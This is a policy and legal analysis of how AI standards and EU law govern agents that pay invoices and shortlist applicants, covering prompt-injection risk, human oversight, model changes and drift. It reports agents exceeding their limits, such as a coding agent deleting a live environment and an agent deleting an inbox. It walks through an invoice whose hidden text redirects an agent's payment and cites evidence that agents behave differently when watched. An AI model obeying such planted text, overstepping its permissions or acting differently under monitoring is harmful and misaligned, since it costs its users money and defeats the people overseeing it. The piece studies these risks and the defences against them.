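Neither of the two best-known voluntary standards for managing AI would make the firm limit its agent's access. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) organises the work into four functions, and the firm could carry them out as follows:

- Govern means setting policies and assigning responsibility. The owner makes the office manager responsible for the agent.
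- Map means describing how the organisation uses the system and what could go wrong. The office manager writes down that the agent reads email and pays bills, and that a malicious invoice could redirect a payment.
- Measure means assessing those risks. The office manager gives the agent ten test invoices, and it handles them all correctly.
- Manage means deciding what to do about each risk and reviewing the decision. The owner accepts the risk, because checking every invoice would take too long, and plans a review in the spring.

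The firm has worked through all four functions, but its agent can still pay any amount to any account. The framework lists accepting a risk as a possible response and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. It calls for security assessments and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves, but it doesn't specify how much access the system should have in the meantime.

ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach, and auditors can certify organisations against it. It follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which an organisation sets objectives and assesses risks, puts its processes into practice, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists controls on matters such as policies, resources, impact assessment and data, and an organisation can leave one out if it justifies the omission. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the standard governs whether an organisation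 has a procedure for assessing impact, not what a model does when tested. The small firm can therefore learn from a certificate on the vendor's website that the vendor manages AI in an orderly way, but not whether the agent will pay a stranger.

A less careful organisation can conform to either document without setting a limit on its agents. A large bank that follows either one will probably restrict its agents, but only because its own risk managers would not accept unlimited payments. Defenders could fairly argue that both documents work as management tools, because anyone who assessed the risk honestly would set a limit, and rules written for particular products would soon be out of date.

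NIST is revising its framework, though agents may not be the main reason. Its notice of the revision mentions the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### How far to trust the Eticas mapping

Galdon Clavell and colleagues at the audit company Eticas tried to measure how well 18 frameworks cover AI risks, including those of agents. Eticas has its own list of risks in ten categories, eight of them public. Its auditors compared these risks by hand with each framework and graded every match, from exact or close down to broad, narrow or related. A summary table shows only the best match for any single risk in each category.

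Security was well covered, with close matches in 11 frameworks, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. Coverage of agentic AI was poor, with only weak matches in the AI Act and NIST's framework and none in ISO/IEC 42001. The close matches for agentic AI were mostly in documents written for agents, such as the OWASP list, a Cloud Security Alliance profile and AIUC-1, a certification scheme.

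These grades warrant caution because the auditors graded other frameworks against their own list, and the paper reports no check of whether a second team would agree. Eticas also sells audits, an interest the paper declares, and may benefit if existing frameworks appear incomplete. Chu's survey has a similar weakness, since one person did all its coding, but Chu published the coding for each paper and a test of how much the results depend on that coding.

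Some of the grades are also hard to reconcile. According to the text, every framework that directly covers agents dates from 2025 or later, yet the table grades AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks published in 2024, as a close match. ISO/IEC 42001 is graded a close match for discrimination because it requires impact assessments. It gets no credit for them under agentic AI, though they would apply equally to an agent that pays invoices.

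The mapping is good evidence that the older frameworks contain few provisions specific to agents. It is weaker evidence that they miss prompt injection, because prompt injection is at least partly a security problem and the frameworks score well on security. But a close match shows only that a framework covers the subject. NIST's framework, for example, matches closely on security but would still allow the small firm's agent to pay anyone.

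### Binding rules in the EU

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also mentions inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, but an invoice with hidden instructions fits both descriptions. Security measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a provider does not have to reduce the success rate of attacks to zero, which no provider could promise.

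The harmonised standard meant to supply the detail is prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a European draft). In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described it as a working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The European standards organisations aimed to finish it in the last quarter of 2026 but had not published it by October. Following the standard gives no presumption of compliance until it is final and the Commission has accepted it.

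The draft's text is confidential, so Nannini and colleagues reason from what Article 15 would require. They argue that a standard for systems with tools must address where developers enforce limits on access, and that developers should enforce them outside the model. An attacker may be able to persuade a model to ignore an instruction never to pay new accounts, but payment software that rejects any account not on an approved list would still block the payment. The drafters may not have had the latest research on this, since the OWASP list appeared too late for their working documents.

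Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves out an agent sold to pay invoices. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of products with digital elements, covers software that connects to other devices or networks, whatever decisions the software makes. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, ship products with secure default settings, limit the ways an attacker could get in and deal with vulnerabilities during a support period. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. A high-risk AI system that meets these requirements will generally count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

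A browser extension that the firm installs on its computers is clearly such a product. An agent that customers reach only through a website is probably not, because the Act covers remote processing only where it supports a product. As in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the law may treat two agents differently because of where their software runs.

The Act also requires manufacturers to sell products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", and it is unclear what this means for a language model. Read strictly, it might prohibit every agent whose system card reports an attack success rate above zero. A regulator would more likely accept some weakness in the model if the surrounding software limited the damage, since the duty depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. That reading makes sense, but the drafters seem to have had ordinary vulnerabilities in mind, which are specific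 flaws that a patch can remove. Nannini and colleagues count 17 standards in preparation for particular types of product, including browsers and operating systems, and these might settle the question for agents that control a browser.

### Security documents written for agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The entries are:

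1. Goal hijacking: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent gains or misuses access.
4. Supply chain weaknesses: a tool or other component has been compromised.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent runs code that nobody intended it to run.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false information stays with the agent and affects later work.
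7. Insecure communication between agents: one agent can deceive or impersonate another.
8. Cascading failures: an error spreads through connected systems.
9. Exploitation of human trust: the agent persuades a person to approve something harmful.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its intended behaviour.

These entries overlap, because OWASP wrote the list for practitioners and one attack often involves several of them. A malicious invoice could hijack the agent's goal, plant a false account number in its memory and make it misuse its payment tool. The list also suggests countermeasures, and it describes what might go wrong in the firm's inbox much more specifically than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The list is voluntary, though a court deciding whether a vendor took reasonable care could treat it as evidence of what the industry knew.

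In January 2026, NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which concentrated on agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves and left out ordinary chatbots. It covered prompt injection, hidden backdoors in models, and models that cause harm without being attacked. NIST also asked how to restrict the environment an agent works in and how far developers can already undo unwanted actions. These questions address the risks of agents taking actions better than most older instruments do, but a request for information imposes no duties.

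The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counted over 80 substantive replies to NIST's request for information on agent security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the institute's digest *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a Princeton submission argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which today's agents do not reach. Lockheed Martin and others proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one that exists for ordinary software.

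NIST's planned overlays are the documents most likely to turn these ideas into specific controls. SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, already includes least privilege, and US federal agencies must use it for their own systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a baseline set. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

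Neither agent overlay exists yet. Only the predictive AI overlay has even an outline, according to NIST's status page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026. That update mainly renamed the project, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The overlays will not bind private companies, but Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often shape purchasing requirements and what supervisors expect, especially in finance.

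A newer federal document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), largely omits hijacked agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. This excludes an agent that follows an adversary's instructions in an invoice.

### An invoice with hidden instructions

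Suppose the firm's inbox receives an invoice for €6,000 that seems to come from its toner supplier. The visible page looks ordinary, but the file also contains hidden text that tells any AI system the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. When the employee asks the agent to deal with last week's bills, the agent opens the invoice and reads both the visible and the hidden text.

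The model may recognise the attack and warn the employee, as the newest models usually do in tests. If the hidden text fools the model, an agent with unrestricted access to the bank account pays the thief. But if the payment software accepts only accounts that an employee has saved, the payment fails. A person then has to add the new account, and can first check with the supplier by calling a number the firm already has.

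This control doesn't rely on the model's judgement, and it causes little inconvenience apart from a short delay when the firm takes on a new supplier. But it doesn't stop every attack. The hidden text could have told the agent to forward the firm's contracts, and preventing that would require a similar limit on where the agent can send email.

| Instrument | Does it apply to this agent? | What would it require here? | Status in December 2026 |
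|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, if the vendor sells it only to pay invoices | Nothing | Begins December 2027 at the earliest |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if the firm installs it as software | The vendor must assess the risk and set secure defaults | Main duties begin December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Yes, for the personal data it handles | Security appropriate to the risk to people | In force |
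| NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | If the firm or vendor adopts them | A considered decision about the risk | Voluntary |
| OWASP's list | If the firm or vendor uses it | Nothing, but it describes the attack and suggests defences | Voluntary |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring the saved list of accounts, because a vendor could hardly call a default secure if it lets an agent pay anyone. Until the Act's duties begin, the firm has to ask for the setting or find it in a menu. The GDPR requires the firm to protect applicants' data but not its own money, so it would matter more if the hidden text had told the agent to send the job applications in the inbox to an outside address.

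The firm is also less likely to get its money back than when the agent confused two suppliers, because a thief will probably have emptied the account. But it has a better argument that it never authorised the payment, since a criminal chose the payee. Under EU payment law, customers bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment if they were grossly negligent with their security credentials, and the bank might argue that a firm was grossly negligent if it let software pay any account it found in an email.

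## Human oversight of actions taken at machine speed

A saved list of accounts protects the firm partly because it brings in a person whenever a payee is new. Many AI laws and frameworks call for human oversight, but the term covers three quite different arrangements:

- Approval before each action: the agent proposes a payment, then waits for the employee to accept or reject it.
- Monitoring with power to intervene: the agent works without asking, while somebody watches and can stop or redirect it.
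- Review afterwards: somebody checks a record of what the agent did and corrects whatever they still can.

Approval can prevent any mistake the person notices, but it takes the most attention. Monitoring takes less, but the person has to spot the problem before the agent finishes. Review comes too late to stop the first wrong payment, though it may prevent a second. Review also needs a useful record. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a bare log may satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty without supporting oversight. If the firm's log shows only that €40,000 left the account at 10:42, nobody can tell from it which invoice the agent relied on.

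### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
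- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so a more autonomous agent generally needs more oversight. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

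Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that anyone be present. That fits the wording, but the article also requires oversight to be effective, and a power to override provides little oversight if nobody is available to use it.

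Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties are weak, because deployers do not clearly have to implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. This seems too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. If a provider's instructions say that a person must check every rejection letter, a firm that lets its agent send them unchecked can hardly claim to have followed the instructions. The criticism is more convincing when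 the instructions are vague.

### The argument that agents cannot comply

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that Article 14 assumes people can follow what an agent is doing and can halt or reverse it. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Agents act faster than people can follow.
2. Some of their actions cannot be undone.
3. After such an action, there may be no safe state for the agent to stop in.
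4. So a stop control does not give people effective oversight of an agent.
5. Article 14 requires effective oversight.
6. Therefore, agents cannot meet Article 14.

This version of the argument goes further than Gardhouse and Oueslati, who say only that oversight "may prove technically infeasible". It is still worth answering because, if it were sound, nobody could lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU once the rules apply.

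One cited example is Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Pressing a stop button after the deletion would not have restored the environment.

Agents take individual steps quickly, but the software that runs them can make any step wait. If a firm's agent prepares a payment at three in the morning, the payment software can hold it until the office opens. The delay does almost no harm when the bill is due in two weeks. It would do a lot of harm if the agent were trading shares or defending a network during an attack, so the argument that agents act too fast for human approval is much stronger in those cases.

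Agents can be hard to watch because they work for a long time, as well as because they work fast. Somebody who watches one for 45 minutes is more likely to get bored than to fall behind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes.

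Actions that cannot be undone may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because a Claude model classified the calls and saw each one without the whole task. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions are usually easy to restore. An office agent that emails and pays suppliers would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

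Developers can also make some actions reversible. An agent can move files to a bin that empties after 30 days, or save an email as a draft. Under EU payment law, a customer can generally cancel a scheduled payment until the end of the business day before it is due, but an instant transfer reaches the recipient within ten seconds. For a deletion like Kiro's, requiring approval first is the better protection.

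Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, which need not be the state it was in before. If the firm stops its agent after one wrong payment, the money has gone, but the agent is in a reasonably safe state because it sends nothing more. Gardhouse and colleagues instead discuss safe states as ones a system returns to when somebody rolls back its actions. But the duty to let people reverse outputs applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not seem to require every action to be reversible.

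Some tasks are dangerous to stop halfway. For example, interrupting an agent after it cancels a firm's insurance policy but before it buys a new one leaves the firm uninsured. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares several kinds of stopping, including the shutdown of a process plant, which operators have to carry out in a set sequence. The agent's developer could similarly make the agent buy the new policy before it cancels the old one.

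A stop control does not amount to oversight by itself. Perez complains that laws rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may do so and what counts as a safe state. Even a simple stop button can go unused. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston spent more than 20 minutes passing a man caught at the bottom of an escalator without pressing the marked button, and he later died. Those riders could see the danger, but a person overseeing an agent may not notice a wrong payment, because it looks much like a correct one.

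Perez also used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. This probably overstates the problem, because a system that somebody stops early may never cause a reported incident. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for it, while many other systems lacked someone with the authority to stop them. The OpenClaw user who watched an agent delete an inbox, for example, could only send it more instructions. The lack of technical means is a reason to put the stop control in the scaffolding.

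But stopping the system is only one of the abilities in Article 14. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight before an agent acts is compatible with the article, as one layer among several. The saved list of accounts is an example, because a person decides whom the agent may pay before it pays anyone.

Some agent designs probably can't comply with Article 14, such as a high-risk agent that takes irreversible actions immediately, with no limits and no approval. Its provider would have to redesign it. But the argument does not show that agents as a class cannot comply. Gardhouse and colleagues' further point, that oversight costs money and removes some of the reason for using an agent, is harder to answer. A vendor may meet Article 14 and still have no buyers for the product.

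### What the draft European standard covers

The harmonised standard on human oversight will be prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The DIN table of contents divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review, with no separate category for approval before each action.

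The draft appears to call for providers to identify risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe" for each, presumably the time a person has to prevent the harm. A separate clause deals with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the draft evidently takes speed into account. Because that clause is in the material on risk management, next to one on selecting and documenting measures, it seems more likely to make providers reduce the risk in another way than to excuse them from oversight.

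Other clauses deal with overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. The testing clause could be the most demanding, because it is much harder to establish that people notice when they should press a stop button than to check that the button exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes the related point that auditors can check documentation against set standards, but traditional compliance tests do not easily cover effective oversight.

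The draft could still change and, like the cybersecurity draft, does not yet give a presumption of compliance. For a standard to give that presumption, its reference must first appear in the EU's Official Journal. In September 2026, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reported finding no harmonised standard for the AI Act there.

### How people supervise agents

Much of the evidence on supervision comes from coding, where agents became common first. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

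Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be partly right, but people interrupt agents for many reasons. Among 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. More automatic approval also doesn't necessarily mean more trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

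Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval fatigue. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call, blocked 89% of the same commands.

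The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also using the results to promote auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Even if auto mode works as well as Anthropic reports, it could not satisfy Article 14 on its own, because the article requires oversight by natural persons. It could help decide which actions a person should see.

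*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people more like the small firm's staff. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

| How permission worked | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
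|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved or rejected every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model reviewed actions and referred some to the person | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person set rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Setting rules in advance blocked fewer unrequested actions than the other methods. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, participants approved it two-thirds of the time.

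Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is reasonable to want even if nobody requested it. The comparison is also not fully random, because all the later recruits went into the group that set rules. Participants had a strong sense of control under all three designs, so a vendor can't show that oversight works by asking customers whether they feel in control.

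Badly written approval prompts also weaken human oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

These findings suggest that agents should ask less often and explain more when they do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, since a reviewer can read five requests carefully but tends to click "approve" by the three-hundredth routine one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes alternatives to yes-or-no prompts, including review of the agent's plan before it starts and warnings about irreversible actions. People seem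 to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though many rejected plans were presumably unsuitable rather than dangerous.

A good approval request also gives context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. An employee asked to approve "send contract.pdf to this address" can't judge the request without knowing that the firm has never written to that address.

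In its February study, Anthropic argued against requiring people to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from having no such rule, but the evidence on fatigue supports its position. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a company that has a person check everything its agent does would comply with Article 14 on paper but lose the protection the article is meant to give. Such a company might not comply even on paper, since the article requires effective oversight and mentions automation bias.

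### An approval rule for the invoice agent

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so the AI Act doesn't require human oversight of an agent sold only to pay invoices, even after December 2027. Other rules sometimes require a person to take part. For example, EU banks generally have to make customers confirm an online payment with two forms of authentication tied to the amount and the payee, with exceptions such as payments to payees on the customer's trusted list.

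According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority has also adopted a rule of thumb that an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals unless a human oversees it. The firm's agent probably combines all three, because it reads emails from strangers, can open job applications and pays sole traders.

The firm could adopt an approval rule like this:

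1. The agent may pay without asking if the account is on the saved list, the amount is under €1,000 and close to what the firm usually pays that supplier, and the day's total stays under €3,000.
2. The payment software holds every other payment until the office manager approves it. If the manager doesn't answer, the payment does not go out.
3. Each request shows the invoice, the account number beside the one on the supplier's last invoice, the usual amount and the deadline for cancelling.
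4. The agent dates every payment at least two business days ahead, and the office manager gets a daily list of what is due to go out.

The exact limits matter less than keeping requests few enough for the manager to read each one properly. As with the saved list, the payment software must enforce the limits. Singapore's framework for agents recommends human checkpoints for similar reasons.

This rule would have held the €40,000 payment because of its size, and the request would have shown that the firm normally pays the second supplier far less. It would also have held the €6,000 invoice with hidden instructions, because the account was new. It might miss a duplicate payment of €300 to a familiar supplier, but the manager could still spot it on the daily list and cancel it in time. The firm could also add a fake invoice every few months to check whether the manager rejects it.

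An agent that shortlists job applicants is high-risk, so Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply to it from December 2027. A stop button would do little here because the harm comes from relying on the list. An owner who approves the agent's top five learns nothing about a strong candidate ranked sixtieth. It would be more useful for the agent to hold all rejection emails until the owner has read a random sample of the low-ranked applications without seeing the agent's scores.

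## Change after release: testing, drift and records

The owner's sample of low-ranked applications shows how the agent judged this month's candidates. It is a weaker guide to next month, because the agent can start ranking people differently even if nobody at the firm changes its settings. Suppose that in 2028, with the high-risk rules in force, the firm uses an agent that its vendor newly assessed and sold for recruitment. The vendor then replaces the underlying model, but the interface looks the same to the owner. Is this still the system that the vendor assessed?

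### How product law deals with change

The AI Act follows a model the EU uses for products such as toys and pressure vessels. The manufacturer shows that the product meets the legal requirements (the conformity assessment), attaches the CE mark and sells it. If somebody later changes the product enough, the law treats it as a new product and the process starts again. The provider of a recruitment agent does this assessment itself, so a second assessment takes time and paperwork but doesn't involve an independent examiner.

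The Act's term for a big enough change is "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

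The second condition gives providers a lot of influence over the outcome. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, points out that a provider can choose how broad to make its first assessment. A broader assessment leaves fewer later changes unforeseen. But there must be some limit, because a provider that writes "we may replace the model" has foreseen the replacement without assessing its effects. For systems that keep learning after release, *Recital 128* of the Act's preamble exempts changes only if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them, and it would be odd not to require the same for a new model.

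The firm's invoice agent is not high-risk, so it has no conformity assessment to compare a change with. These rules don't limit how often its vendor can replace the model.

### Four ways an agent can change

**A replaced model.** CERRE considers nearly the same case as the firm's, in which the vendor of a hiring system installs a newer general-purpose model and the system's predictive accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the vendor anticipated in the first assessment. The exception for learning systems probably doesn't help the vendor, because it covers systems that adapt automatically, and here the vendor swapped a component. The vendor could have planned for the swap by specifying tests that any new model must pass, such as a fixed set of past applications and a maximum difference in results between men and women. If it installs the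 new model without such a plan, the change is probably a substantial modification.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification also matters for older agents, which stay exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats the two tests as equivalent in substance, so a vendor that swaps models without a plan could lose the exemption.

**New tools.** According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that chooses among tools in a documented catalogue is behaving as its provider foresaw, if the provider tested and assessed that behaviour. If the vendor adds a tool outside the catalogue that lets the recruitment agent search applicants' social media, the agent gains new information and new ways to discriminate. A provider that never assessed this should expect to repeat the assessment. Smaller adjustments are harder to classify. In one of CERRE's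 examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's own settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code stays the same.

Suppose the owner turns down three applicants who live far away, and the agent saves a note about this and then ranks distant applicants lower. The vendor could foresee that the agent would have a memory, but not what this owner's decisions would add to it. The vendor could still limit what the agent can save, test how saved notes affect rankings, or clear the memory between vacancies.

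Gradual changes in a system's behaviour fit product law badly because they have no clear date. The European Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product rules, treats changed software as a new product only if someone makes the changed version available or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues doubt that this happens when a copy already in use gradually changes its behaviour. Article 3(23) of the AI Act avoids part of the problem because it has no such condition, but the provider still has to decide when a series of small changes has become a substantial one.

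**Changed websites.** A job board might redesign its application page, causing the agent, which reads the screen, to mistake the year an applicant left school for years of experience. The definition covers only "a change to an AI system", so the redesign is not a substantial modification, even if the agent then performs badly. The same can happen when one AI system depends on another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update that improves the first system is not a substantial modification of either, but the second now receives scores unlike those in its own tests, and its alarms may become less reliable.

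CERRE recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rules, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a large one. Software companies would benefit from this approach, and Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series. The approach is still sensible, because vendors might delay useful fixes if each one required a new assessment. But the periodic check seems essential, because without it a vendor could change an agent completely through a series of small updates. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

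### Drift that nobody can trace

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how an agent acts, as with the owner's distant applicants. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose drift is untraceable. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements, and must keep checking this after release.
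2. The conformity assessment covers only behaviour that the provider foresaw and tested.
3. An agent's behaviour can drift beyond that.
4. If the provider cannot trace the drift, it cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as assessed.
5. A provider that cannot tell this cannot show that the agent meets the requirements.
6. Therefore, nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk agent with untraceable drift.

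The April 2026 paper presents this as current law, but since the July postponement its argument applies no earlier than December 2027.

A provider can avoid this conclusion by making the drift traceable. Nannini and colleagues suggest saving dated versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment results, and setting thresholds that trigger a reassessment. They also suggest a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the legal definition. Tracing drift may be difficult in practice. They cite research by Rath that measured drift in groups of agents but found that it followed irregular paths that existing monitoring tools were not designed to detect.

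Step 5 is the weakest, because a provider might be able to show compliance without tracing every change in behaviour if software outside the model strictly limits what the agent can do. For example, the saved list of accounts keeps an invoice agent from paying a stranger, whatever is in its memory. Such limits work less well for recruitment. An agent that gradually starts to mark down older applicants may never exceed its permissions, because the harm is in how it ranks them.

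The argument seems right about agents whose judgement is the main risk, if their drift really can't be traced, but it doesn't show how many agents are like that. It is best read as a case for better records and tests, rather than for a ban on agents that adapt.

### Accuracy over fifty steps

To detect drift, a provider needs something to measure. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the measures in Article 15, which are accuracy, consistency and robustness, are all inadequate for agents. Many tasks, like the housing office's, have no single right answer to measure accuracy against. Consistency usually means little variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same faults as those measures.

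Even where there is a right answer, a score may not show how the agent reached it. An agent that always picks the first supplier on a list will pass a test if the right supplier happens to come first. Asking the model to explain its choice is not a reliable check, because the explanation may not match what determined the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite evidence that agents can behave differently when they expect monitoring, which could make pre-release results look better than the agent's later work.

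Long tasks create a further problem. Article 15 does not specify whether the accuracy figure that providers must declare should describe one step or the whole task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For a 50-step task with 99% success per step:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

An agent that a vendor could honestly call 99% accurate would complete the task without an error only about 60% of the time.

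| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

To complete 99% of 50-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.98% of steps.

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. If the agent misreads a supplier's name at step 3, it may well go wrong at steps 4, 5 and 6. When errors cluster like this, more tasks are error-free for the same average success rate per step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time overall, the share of error-free tasks could be anywhere from 50%, if no task contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few tasks.

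An error also doesn't always ruin the task, since the agent may click the wrong link, notice and go back. But one wrong step is enough to ruin it if that step is a payment. The calculation therefore shows why figures for single steps can mislead, but it does not predict how often agents fail. A provider would do better to declare how often the agent finishes the whole task correctly and how often it makes an error that nobody can undo.

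Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the best of the three measures because it concerns behaviour under changing conditions. They object that the Act treats it mainly as protection against technical faults, through backups and fail-safe plans. Those would not have stopped the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which raised margins at drivers' expense without any component failing. But these measures are only one way that robustness "may" be achieved under Article 15, so a regulator could also expect tests on redesigned websites and long tasks. Article 9, on risk management, also requires providers to review risks throughout the system's life, but it covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

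### Records that could reveal a change

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations that may make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification. They must also help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Legislators evidently expected some important changes to emerge during use rather than through a vendor's scheduled releases.

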